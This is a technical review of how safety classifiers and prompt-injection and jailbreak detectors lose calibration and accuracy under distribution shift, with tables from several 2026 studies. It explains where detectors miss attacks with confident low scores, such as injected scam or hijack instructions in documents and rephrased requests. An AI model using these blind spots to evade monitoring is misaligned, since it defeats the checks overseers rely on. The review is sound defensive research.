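Wu and Resnick also estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube during 2022, using Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Crowdworkers had labelled about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021. Estimates that assumed label shift differed from those that assumed a stable calibration curve by much more than the sampling error, and late in the year the choice of assumption determined whether Twitter appeared more or less toxic than Reddit. In May 2022 a new version of the classifier began giving many comments lower scores. The label-shift estimates fell sharply, while the stable-curve estimates, with the curve fitted again for the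 new version, changed only slightly. Wu and Resnick consider the stable curve the better assumption for toxicity, since the comments probably did not become less toxic that month.

It is less clear which assumption suits misuse. Wu and Resnick suggest asking whether the label causes the content or the content causes the label. A disease causes symptoms, so label shift is plausible in medicine, whereas the words of a comment cause readers to find it toxic, which fits a stable curve better. By this reasoning, label shift suits misuse better if misuse means a harmful intention, which comes before the words, and a stable curve suits it better if misuse means text that breaks a written policy, since the words then determine the label. Attackers who rewrite their requests to get lower scores violate both assumptions, because they change the distribution of scores for misuse and raise the misuse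 rate among low scores.

Wu and Resnick recommend repeating both estimates with a second, independent classifier and preferring the assumption under which the classifiers agree. They also recommend labelling a second sample from the new traffic to see what has stayed the same. They warn about calibration sets in which the operator has deliberately labelled more high-scoring items. Such sampling leaves the calibration curve intact but distorts the base rate and the score distributions of both classes. The operator therefore has to reweight the sample to match the original traffic before using the odds correction or EM.

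### What no map of the score can do

Even with unlimited new labels, no recalibration map can separate an attack from a benign request with the same score. This matters most when attackers find a way to get low scores. Suppose they learn to phrase 500 attacks so that the attacks land in a bin with 50,000 benign requests. Recalibrating on fresh labels will correctly raise the bin's probability to about 0.01. But if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for blocking is about 0.048, so the filter passes the whole bin, including all 500 attacks. Blocking the bin would do more harm, because it would cause 50,000 false alarms, and 500 misses are only as bad as 10,000.

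The new labels are still useful because they show that the attacks are getting through. To stop them without blocking everyone else, the filter needs information that the score does not contain. A map that also uses group membership, as in multicalibration, can separate the attacks if they share a recognisable feature. Otherwise the operator has to retrain the classifier or add another one.

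## Experiments on safety classifiers under shift

Before guard models existed, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reported a large comparison of methods for estimating a model's uncertainty on shifted data. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) cites it for the finding that these estimates become much less reliable under shift. A temperature fitted on the original data may therefore be wrong for new data. The 2021 paper proposes two post-hoc methods, one of them a form of temperature scaling. Both estimate how far the data have shifted by comparing the model's outputs on new data with its outputs on corrupted copies of the old data.

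Six studies from 2026 tested safety classifiers on data unlike the data used to train them or set their thresholds. All six used raw scores, and none fitted a recalibration map. When these papers mention calibrating a detector, they usually mean choosing its threshold. Their results fall into three groups:

- **Probabilities:** the scores are wrong as probabilities, but the classifier still ranks items well and the filter's error rates hold. A new map can repair this.
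- **Operating point:** the classifier still separates misuse from benign items, but the old threshold now gives different error rates. A new threshold can repair this.
- **Ranking:** the scores of misuse and benign items overlap more than before. Neither a new map nor a new threshold can restore the lost separation.

The error rates at the old threshold can help distinguish a moved operating point from a worse ranking. If the ROC curve is unchanged, the detection and false-positive rates rise or fall together. If detection falls while false positives rise, the ranking must have worsened.

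### Detectors that miss with confidence

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three published detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads, such as an email. One detector is from ProtectAI, and the other two are versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the benign items in a benchmark of short prompts, then kept that threshold for all other data. The new attacks in that data included jailbreaks and instructions added to emails and tables. The added instructions were meant either to insert scams and false information or to hijack the answer, for example by making the model reply in another language.

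| Detector | Test data | Attacks missed | Benign items flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | Original benchmark | 55% | 1.0% | 0.882 |
| ProtectAI | Jailbreaks | 14% | 1.3% | 0.986 |
| ProtectAI | Scams in documents | 65% | 39.7% | 0.444 |
| ProtectAI | Hijacks in documents | 69% | 39.7% | 0.424 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Original benchmark | 53% | 1.0% | 0.942 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Jailbreaks | 1% | 16.6% | 0.993 |
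| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Scams in documents | 22% | 14.5% | 0.894 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Hijacks in documents | 69% | 14.5% | 0.625 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | Original benchmark | 84% | 1.0% | 0.777 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | Jailbreaks | 8% | 19.6% | 0.955 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | Scams in documents | 90% | 2.7% | 0.694 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | Hijacks in documents | 97% | 2.7% | 0.585 |

Miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%, but the missed attacks had very low scores. Biswas measures this with severity, the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's score. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were at least ten misses.

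Much of this consistency follows from the low thresholds of 0.004, 0.021 and 0.028. A missed attack scores below the threshold by definition, so severity could not have been lower than 0.972. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the average score of the missed attacks was about 0.001 to 0.007, at most about half the threshold.

A filter that used these scores as probabilities would still make bad decisions. In the earlier example with human review, items scoring below 0.01 passed unchecked, so a typical missed attack would never reach a reviewer. The missed attacks could also do harm. When Biswas ran the document attacks on two small language models, 41% succeeded on one and 43% on the other, with no clear difference in success rate between attacks that a detector had missed and those it had caught.

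### Pooled and attack-only error

Biswas argues that ordinary ECE, computed on attacks and benign items together, cannot reveal confident misses when attacks are rare. Suppose m attacks among N items each score at most e. Their severity is at least 1 − e, but they add at most m/N to the pooled ECE, because each item has weight 1/N and a gap of at most 1. For example, 50 attacks with scores of 0.001 among 100,000 requests add at most 0.0005, so the pooled ECE can be close to zero even if the detector misses every attack.

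For example, Biswas tests the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on scams in documents. Its pooled ECE was only 0.062, but its attack-only error, the average distance between an attack's score and 1, was 0.907. The test set held 60 attacks and 778 benign documents, so a detector that gave every document a score of 0 would have had a pooled ECE of 60/838, or 0.072, which is only slightly worse.

The attack-only error is not a test of calibration, though. A calibrated classifier should give some attacks low scores. Among items with a probability of 0.1, a tenth should be attacks, and each of those adds 0.9 to the attack-only total. For a calibrated classifier, with p as its prediction and π as the base rate, the attack-only error is

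E[p(1 − p)] / π,

which is the refinement loss divided by the base rate. It is zero only if every prediction is 0 or 1. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 100 requests a probability of 0.5 and another 1,000 a probability of 0.01. There are then 50 + 10 = 60 attacks, and the attack-only error is (50 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.99)/60 = 0.58, although the pooled ECE is zero. On the scam documents, a classifier that always predicted the base rate would be perfectly calibrated and have an attack-only error of 0.93.

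A detector can also be useful despite a calibration error of 0.907 on attacks alone. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 still caught 78% of the scams, because most of their scores were low as probabilities but above its threshold of 0.004. Much the same objection applies to the high ECEs that Liu and colleagues found on jailbreak prompts, since every prompt in that set was harmful.

Testing whether low scores are calibrated requires checking what fraction of the low-scoring items are attacks. This detector gave every document it passed a score below 0.4%. On the scam documents, it passed 13 attacks and about 665 benign documents, so about 1.9% of the documents it passed were attacks. On the hijacks, it passed 104 attacks and the same benign documents, so 13.5% were attacks. The scores were far too low for both test sets.

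That conclusion depends on the base rate. If only one document in a thousand contained a hijack and the error rates stayed the same, about 0.08% of the passed documents would be attacks, and scores below 0.4% might be about right or even too high. Severity and attack-only error do not change with the base rate, which Biswas counts as an advantage, so they are useful for comparing detectors but cannot show whether a score is a good probability for a particular stream of traffic.

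### What a fitted map would have done

ProtectAI's detector on jailbreaks is the closest case to a failure of the probabilities alone. It had an AUROC of 0.986 and flagged 1.3% of benign prompts, close to the intended 1%, but its pooled ECE was 0.087. The shift did not cause this error, since the ECE was already 0.238 on the original benchmark. A calibration map fitted on that benchmark might have removed much of the error before the shift.

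Biswas did not fit such a map, but the published counts allow a simple two-bin version for the larger Prompt-Guard-2, split at the frozen threshold of 0.004. On the original benchmark, the upper bin holds 123 attacks and 4 benign prompts, and the lower bin holds 140 attacks and 395 benign prompts. Histogram binning would assign attack probabilities of 0.97 to the upper bin and 0.26 to the lower. The missed attacks would no longer look almost certainly safe, so that near-certainty comes from the raw score values and not from the detector's ranking.

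The documents have a lower share of attacks, so this map's values for them are corrected with the odds formula. The next table compares the corrected values with the true share of attacks in each bin.

| Bin | Original benchmark | Scams, corrected map | Scams, true share | Hijacks, corrected map | Hijacks, true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.004 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
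| Scores below 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The map fails badly in the upper bin, where a filter acts. The odds correction assumes that benign items keep their old score distribution, but the detector flagged 14.5% of benign documents, compared with 1% of benign prompts. The original upper bin contains only four benign examples, so its estimate is imprecise, but sampling noise is too small to explain the gap between the predicted 0.78 and the observed 0.29.

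Refitting the two bins on labelled documents would correct the probabilities. For scams, the new values would be 0.29 and 0.02, which are still useful because one bin is about fifteen times as risky as the other. For hijacks, they would be 0.29 and 0.14. These values would be accurate but of little use to the filter, because the detector separates hijacks from ordinary documents so poorly.

### Thresholds in the wrong place

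The larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a different problem on the jailbreak data, where its old threshold was too low. It ranked the prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993, but flagged 16.6% of the benign ones instead of 1%. At the same thresholds, ProtectAI's detector also flagged 46% of harmless prompts that contained words typical of prompt injections, and the two versions of Prompt-Guard-2 flagged 19% and 13%.

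Biswas found the opposite error when using a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as the detector. At its frozen threshold, it missed 80.5% of hijacks despite an AUROC of 0.909. Biswas attributes this purely to the operating point. The threshold was clearly too high, since the model flagged only 0.1% of benign documents. However, the paper does not report how many hijacks the model would catch at a 1% false-positive rate, and an AUROC of 0.909 does not guarantee that it would catch most of them.

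*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a threshold keeps its false-positive rate under distribution shift. The researchers studied jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal activations or gradients, along with a simpler one that flags text to which the model assigns a low probability. They ran five detectors on each of four language models and set every threshold to flag 5% of 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then measured the false-positive rates on ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain prompts from real chatbot users.

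The detector MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model had false-positive rates above 5%. With only 200 prompts for setting the threshold, chance alone could produce a rate of up to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that too. The small sample was not the main cause, because Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK had a lower false-positive rate with a threshold set on equally small samples from ToxicChat than with one set on Dolly.

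Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought the false-positive rate back to roughly 5% but lowered detection. The table shows this for a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the language model's activations, with detection averaged over twelve families of jailbreaks.

| Language model | ToxicChat prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
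|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The detection rates at the Dolly threshold were high partly because the probe was flagging two to four times as many real users as intended. Measuring detection on attacks and false positives on Dolly would therefore have overrated the probe. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not perfectly. This suggests that benign prompts from real users, even users of another service, are likely to be better for setting a threshold than a curated set.

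### Long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a shift in prompt length. The team at Google DeepMind trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and chose each probe's threshold on short prompts. The long test prompts combined a coding question or a harmful request with large amounts of code, and those representing ordinary traffic averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

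| Probe | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention, weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads, highest values | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention, highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
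| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

Much of this pattern comes from how a probe combines its values for individual tokens. A probe that averages them can miss a harmful request in a prompt of hundreds of thousands of tokens, because the request barely changes the average. A probe that takes the highest value is more likely to flag a harmless prompt when it is long, because any one of its many tokens could score high.

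In the first three rows, the share of ordinary prompts flagged and the share of attacks detected moved in the same direction, as they would if the threshold were in the wrong place. A separate threshold for long prompts might therefore have helped, but the paper gives no AUROC for them, so it is unclear how much. The linear probe flagged 0.9% of long attacks and 0.5% of long ordinary prompts, which is little better than chance at that threshold and suggests that its ranking had worsened too.

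Kramár and colleagues changed the probes instead of their thresholds. Their rolling attention probe handled long prompts well even though it was trained only on short ones. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

They also tried sending prompts to a full language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, when the probe's score fell between two thresholds. This sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini and gave a lower weighted error than the probe or Gemini alone, though the uncertainty was large. Biswas expects this kind of referral to help little, because the injections missed in that study had such low scores. The Gemini result suggests that how much referral helps depends on the classifier, since some of this probe's errors had intermediate scores.

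### The best threshold as a test of calibration

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. After merging two similar datasets, Fomin set aside one dataset at a time, trained a linear probe on the rest and tested it on the held-out one. Every probe used the default threshold of 0.5, but the threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

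These thresholds also say something about calibration, which Fomin did not measure directly. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × (attacks flagged) / (all attacks + all items flagged).

F1 is twice the number of attacks caught, divided by the sum of the number of items flagged and the total number of attacks. Flagging one more item with probability p of being an attack adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 whenever p is greater than half the current F1. If the scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1, so it is never above 0.5.

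On deepset's prompt-injection dataset, the best threshold was 0.01, and using 0.5 instead lowered F1 by 8 percentage points. A calibrated probe would have a best threshold of 0.01 only if its best F1 were 0.02, so the scores on this dataset must have been much too low. The threshold of 0.73 is weaker evidence that scores on another dataset were too high, because using 0.5 there lowered F1 by less than one point. A single recalibration map for all the datasets could not have corrected such different errors.

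### Rankings that no threshold can repair

On documents, ProtectAI's detector caught 31% to 35% of attacks, down from 45% on the original benchmark, and its false-positive rate rose from 1% to almost 40%. The problem was worse than a misplaced threshold because its AUROC was below 0.5, which means benign documents tended to score higher than documents with attacks.

To test whether new thresholds would help, Biswas chose them on the benign documents themselves, again for a false-positive rate of 1%. ProtectAI's detector then missed 98% of scams and 99% of hijacks. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 68% of scams and 96% of hijacks, and the smaller one missed every hijack. Histogram binning could in principle reverse a ranking that is worse than chance, but reversing an AUROC of 0.42 gives only 0.58. Biswas attributes the failure to the detectors' reliance on harmful wording, which is absent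 from an instruction to answer in another language.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) studied the same difficulty with requests on sensitive topics. Schwarz trained probes on the activations of five language models, using 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests. The main test used 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair shared a topic and had similar phrasing, but one asked for harmful help and the other for legitimate work, such as analysing malware instead of deploying it.

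In the next table, the balanced error is the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate, so guessing gives 0.5. For the last column, Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the others.

| Language model | AUROC on broad data | AUROC on the pairs | Harmless requests blocked, out of 70 | Balanced error, old threshold | Balanced error, new thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
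| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 69 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 57 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 68 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 48 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The two balanced-error columns show that new thresholds lowered balanced error by 0.14 to 0.21, so that part of the error was due to the operating point. The remaining 0.23 to 0.33 came mostly from overlapping scores. XSTest, a common test of overblocking, would not have revealed either problem, because the old thresholds blocked at most 3 of its 250 safe prompts.

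The probes still scored the harmful request higher than its harmless partner in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs. Much of the overlap must therefore come from differences between topics, with harmless requests on one topic scoring higher than harmful ones on another. Separate thresholds or calibration maps for different topics might recover some of the loss, but an operator would need enough labelled requests on each topic.

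Schwarz got much better results by training new classifiers on the pairs. For the three language models tested, the AUROC on held-out pairs was between 0.980 and 0.995, and the balanced error fell to between 0.04 and 0.11. The activations therefore contained information that the original probes did not use. Some of the improvement may come from regularities in the wording, since language models wrote the requests. A classifier that used only the words and two-word phrases in each request reached an AUROC of 0.955 when trained on the pairs.

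Fomin's probes also ranked prompts less well on datasets they were not trained on. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Across four language models, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. One likely reason is that a probe can learn to recognise the datasets instead of the attacks. Eleven of the 17 held-out datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, and a classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time.

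Part of the drop may come from inconsistent score scales rather than worse ranking by the individual probes. Fomin calculated the AUROC of 0.912 by pooling scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.3 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. Recalibrating each probe separately could correct this. The results for individual datasets avoid the problem. Among the six datasets that contained both attacks and benign prompts, the AUROC varied widely, from 0.655 to 0.994.

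### When the embeddings change

Many safety classifiers take embeddings from a language model as input, so an update to that model can also shift their inputs, even when the text stays the same. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* by adding noise to the embeddings. They trained a logistic regression to detect toxicity on 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, and kept it fixed as they increased the noise.

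Without noise, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90. At a noise level of 0.028, its AUROC was 0.50 and its accuracy was about 52%, so it did no better than chance. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. The noise changes the sign of many logits without making them much smaller, so the classifier's confidence stays high when it is wrong. Someone who monitored only the average confidence could easily underestimate how much performance had dropped.

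The simulated change was much larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They describe a noise level of 0.02 as a rotation of about 1°, but their formula adds noise of that size to every coordinate of an embedding with length 1. With 896 coordinates, the total noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, which rotates the embedding by about 31°. They also warn that real updates may behave differently. The experiment therefore shows what happens after a severe change, and we can't use it to estimate how much damage a normal update does.

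It is also an example of a ranking failure that recalibration could hide. The reported ECE rose from 1.2% to 22.6% at the highest noise level. A calibration map refitted on new labels would give nearly every comment a probability of about 0.5, the share that is toxic, so the ECE would fall to almost zero even though the ranking had not improved.

### A high AUROC and few detections

A detector can also rank prompts well overall but poorly at low false-positive rates, which barely lowers its AUROC. After Tehabsim and colleagues reset MTK's threshold on real users' prompts, the detector had an AUROC of 0.918 on one family of suffix attacks against Llama-3 but caught only 0.2% of them. They call this an operating-point failure because the overall ranking was good. But the threshold was already set for the intended false-positive rate of 5%, so the operator could catch more of these attacks only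 by accepting more false alarms.

A small increase in false alarms can greatly improve detection. With Llama-2, MTK's detection of the same family rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. An operator with fine control over the threshold might accept that increase. With ten equal-mass bins and almost entirely benign traffic, the operator could not choose between the two thresholds, because both would lie inside the top bin. At a false-positive rate of 1%, none of the detectors that use the model's internals caught more than 42% of attacks on average, although their average AUROC was as high as 0.962.

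Improving the ranking requires changing the detector, which can reduce its detection of other attacks. MTK compares a prompt with stored examples of harmless and malicious prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious examples with prompts resembling the suffix attacks and then reset the threshold. With Llama-3, detection of the suffix attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, the same change reduced detection of the suffix attacks from 44% to 32% and of the other families from 47% to 9.5%.

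## Detecting shift and recalibrating in service

Once a recalibration map is in service, its operator sees every new score immediately but gets the true labels late, for a small share of items, or never. The scores alone can signal a change in traffic, but the operator needs fresh labels to check whether the map's probabilities are still accurate.

### Alarms on unlabelled scores

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a standard alarm called the sliding-window Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of scores from before any shift. For each possible score x, it finds the share of items at or below x in both sets. The KS statistic is the largest difference between the two shares:

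D = max over x of | F_recent(x) − F_reference(x) |

If 90% of the reference items scored below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent ones did, D is at least 0.3. To choose the alarm threshold, Leong ran the test on 50 streams of benign prompts, noted the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

The trial covered four classifiers: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two smaller fine-tuned models with the same architecture, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation. The five shifts were paraphrased harmful prompts, Singlish prompts, long texts, public jailbreaks, and prompts with machine-optimised suffixes. Each shifted stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the alarm went off after the shift began and did not go off on a matching benign stream. Every shifted stream eventually set off the alarm, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms.

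With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 items. Delays ranged from about 24 items for DeBERTa on public jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard 3 on Singlish, so a delay measured on one classifier is a poor guide to the delay on another.

These results measure how well the test detects a change in the score distribution, not a loss of accuracy. The reference prompts were benign and most of the shifted ones were harmful, so even a perfect classifier would have set off the alarm. The alarm still went off in the long-text condition, where a length limit removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 texts.

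Leong took 22 suffix attacks that DeBERTa had missed and streamed them through it again. DeBERTa scored most of them at about 0.01, as it does benign prompts, and its alarm missed them in 38 of 40 runs. The small number of attacks made detection harder, but the main difficulty is that any attack with a benign score barely changes the overall distribution of scores.

Rare misuse is also hard to detect because a change in a fraction ε of traffic can raise D by at most ε, apart from chance variation. If misuse grows fivefold, from 0.5% to 2.5% of traffic, D rises by at most 0.02, even if the classifier separates misuse perfectly. Leong's alarm thresholds for DeBERTa with a window of 100 were 0.19 and 0.29, depending on the size of the reference set. Detecting a difference of 0.02 in a single test would require a window of about 4,600 items.

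In a simulation, the KS test detected the shift 80% of the time only once shifted items made up 20% of traffic. A CUSUM test, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at 4%, after about 930 items. But Leong ran CUSUM twice on more varied benign traffic and got contradictory results. It raised a false alarm on every stream in one run, while its false-alarm rate barely changed in the other.

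Varied traffic also led the KS test to raise more false alarms. When Leong mixed ordinary benign prompts with code, creative writing and longer conversations, the share of DeBERTa's benign streams that set off a false alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. In the main trial, between 2.0% and 9.5% of 500-prompt benign streams set off the alarm, depending on the classifier. Even at these rates, an operator monitoring 100,000 benign requests a day in blocks of 500 would get about 4 to 19 false alarms daily.

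In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran a test of overall text drift on toxic-comment data alongside monitors for attacks on identity groups, model uncertainty and missed toxic comments. The monitors detected risks that the overall test missed. The monitor for missed comments used true labels, which a live service rarely has in time. Xin and colleagues suggest replacing the labels with delayed reviews or disagreement between models.

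### Reweighting without labels

After an alarm, Leong tried to adapt the filter without new labels by using conformal prediction, which gives each item a set of plausible labels. The method uses a calibration set to decide how readily to include a label, so that the true label is included for a chosen share of items, such as 90%. This share, called the coverage, is guaranteed only if new items come from the same distribution as the calibration set. A filter can send an item to a reviewer when the item's set contains both "misuse" and "benign", or neither.

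Leong gave more weight to calibration examples that resembled the new traffic, using an estimate of the density ratio. Leong trained a logistic regression to distinguish the embeddings of old items from those of new ones, then weighted each calibration example by the model's odds that it was new, limited to between 0.1 and 10.

Reweighting the calibration examples failed for three of the four classifiers. The embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, but there were only 300 calibration examples, so the regression separated old items from new ones perfectly. It gave every calibration example almost no chance of being new, so all the weights ended up at the lower limit of 0.1 and no example counted more than another. Reweighting would have no effect on histogram binning either in this case, because Σwy/Σw equals the old share of misuse when every w is 0.1.

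An operator could easily overlook this because the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², was 300 out of a possible 300, which usually means that the weights are well behaved. Testing the regression on held-out examples is more informative. Leong did this for one of the smaller models, using two random groups from the same benign data. The regression separated the groups with 94% accuracy on its training examples, but its AUROC on held-out examples was 0.53, close to guessing.

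Leong stopped the weights from collapsing by reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On the public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. Leong measured this recovery only on the jailbreaks. The weights still collapsed for ShieldGemma with 64 dimensions, and for both models with 128.

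Recovering the coverage may have left many more items with both labels, and those items would have needed a reviewer. The weights change only the cut-off for admitting labels to the sets, so coverage can rise only if some sets get larger. Leong did not measure how many items ended up with both labels. The test also went beyond covariate shift, because all the calibration examples were benign and all the new ones were harmful. Reweighting benign examples gives no estimate of how often the new prompts are misuse.

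### Estimating whether the filter is right

Some methods estimate the chance that each verdict is correct. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) do this in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, using a safety classifier's internal activations. They train one logistic regression for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones, apply Platt scaling to each, and reverse any verdict they estimate is more likely wrong than right. The labels came from a language model applying a written policy. On held-out data from the same source, the estimates had an ECE of 0.011 to 0.014.

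Across three classifiers and two datasets, the method caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed. A version that used only the classifier's score did worse in every combination, catching between 3% and 70%, because the activations contain information about harm that is lost in the score. For Llama Guard 3 on one dataset, the score-only version caught 22% and the full method caught 70%.

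Sandoval and Topcu also used these estimates to detect drift, by counting the verdicts that looked doubtful. They slowly added attacks from a new category of harm to traffic judged by Llama Guard 3. An alarm based on the count went off in all 100 runs, when attacks made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. A simpler method, a KS test on the ordinary scores, did about as well. It also detected drift in all 100 runs, at a median of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms on 90 drift-free streams, whereas the doubtful-verdict alarm raised 14.

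The low ECE applies only to familiar data, and Sandoval and Topcu say that calibration between refits is an assumption. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested calibration on unfamiliar data. They had in mind services whose privacy rules forbid reading the traffic, so nobody can label it. They trained separate models on 12 public datasets at a time to predict whether a guard model's verdict was right, and tested them on a thirteenth. The best average ECE was 0.206, compared with 0.307 for assuming that the same guard model was always right.

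The estimates were better at ranking. In the combination with the best ECE, the AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones was 0.78. With the best rankings, the most trusted 24% to 36% of verdicts had an error rate of 10% or less. But Faulkner and colleagues needed labels from the test datasets to find those cutoffs. Without such labels, an operator can use the estimates to decide which items to check first, but not to determine the filter's accuracy.

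### Repair with fresh labels

When labels are available, operators can use them to check whether a repair has worked. In their trial, Sandoval and Topcu audited 300 items after each alarm and used the results to update the correctness estimates. They then tested the update on another 300 labelled items. The update passed if, compared with before the drift, the detection rate was at most five percentage points lower and the share of safe items blocked was at most five points higher. If it failed, they could enlarge the audit up to three times.

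Updates passed in 79 of 100 episodes, usually at the first attempt, with a median of 600 labels per episode including the test. Much of this success did not come from the new labels, because the old estimates were often already good enough. The update improved detection in only 44 of the 79 episodes, and the median gain was 1.4 points. The test was also imprecise. In one episode, only 47 of its 300 items were unsafe, so each of those changed the detection rate by two points.

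Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, studied a stricter use of labels called certified selective prediction. The system acts only on items above a score threshold, and exact binomial limits must show that enough of those decisions are right. Their shift experiments used a model that sorts digital assistant requests by purpose. This is not a safety task, but the statistics are the same. The target was 90% precision, meaning 90% of the decisions the system acts on are correct.

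The first kind of shift was a change in the base rate, with requests outside the assistant's scope rising to 30% of traffic. The model gets these requests wrong if it acts on them. The second was a conditional shift, in which the inputs stayed the same but a share of the confident predictions that used to be right became wrong. That share is the severity of the shift.

| Shift | Response | Precision | Share of traffic acted on |
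|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, 30% out of scope | Old threshold | 75.3% | not stated |
| Base rate, 30% out of scope | Reweighting with the true base rates | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Base rate, 30% out of scope | Reweighting with estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Conditional, 5% severity | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Conditional, 10% severity | New labels | none certified | 0% |

Reweighting with the true base rates restored precision, but the system then had to hand off more than half of the traffic. With estimated weights, it acted on more traffic but missed the precision target. New labels corrected for the milder conditional shift, though the system handed off a similar share of traffic. Under the more severe conditional shift, the system could no longer certify any threshold, so it stopped acting.

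Monitoring detected shifts too slowly to prevent harm in the meantime. Priye and colleagues labelled 5% of traffic, and within 2,000 probes their monitor caught only 11.3% of conditional shifts of 2.5% severity. A power calculation shows why. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 540 labels to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7.5% four times out of five. If the operator labels one request in twenty, collecting that many labels takes about 10,800 requests.

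### How many labels a ten-bin map needs

Gupta and Ramdas's bound requires about 12,000 randomly sampled labels to keep all ten equal-mass bins within 0.05 of their true rates. When misuse is rare, however, the low bins need more precision than that, and the top bins need to be narrower. The table shows a binning map with this design for traffic with a base rate of about 0.5%, using five wide bins for the low scores and progressively narrower bins above them.

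| Bins | Share of traffic in each | Misuse rate | Labels needed in each | Random labels needed to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five low bins | 18% | 0.0002 | 300 | 1,700 |
| Three middle bins | 3% | 0.03 | 3,100 | 103,000 |
| One high bin | 0.9% | 0.15 | 540 | 60,000 |
| Top bin | 0.1% | 0.90 | 140 | 140,000 |

The precision standard differs by bin. For the low bins, 300 labels with no misuse among them are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the misuse rate is below 0.01. The middle and high bins have enough labels to estimate each rate to within a fifth of its value, and the top bin has enough to estimate its rate to within 0.05.

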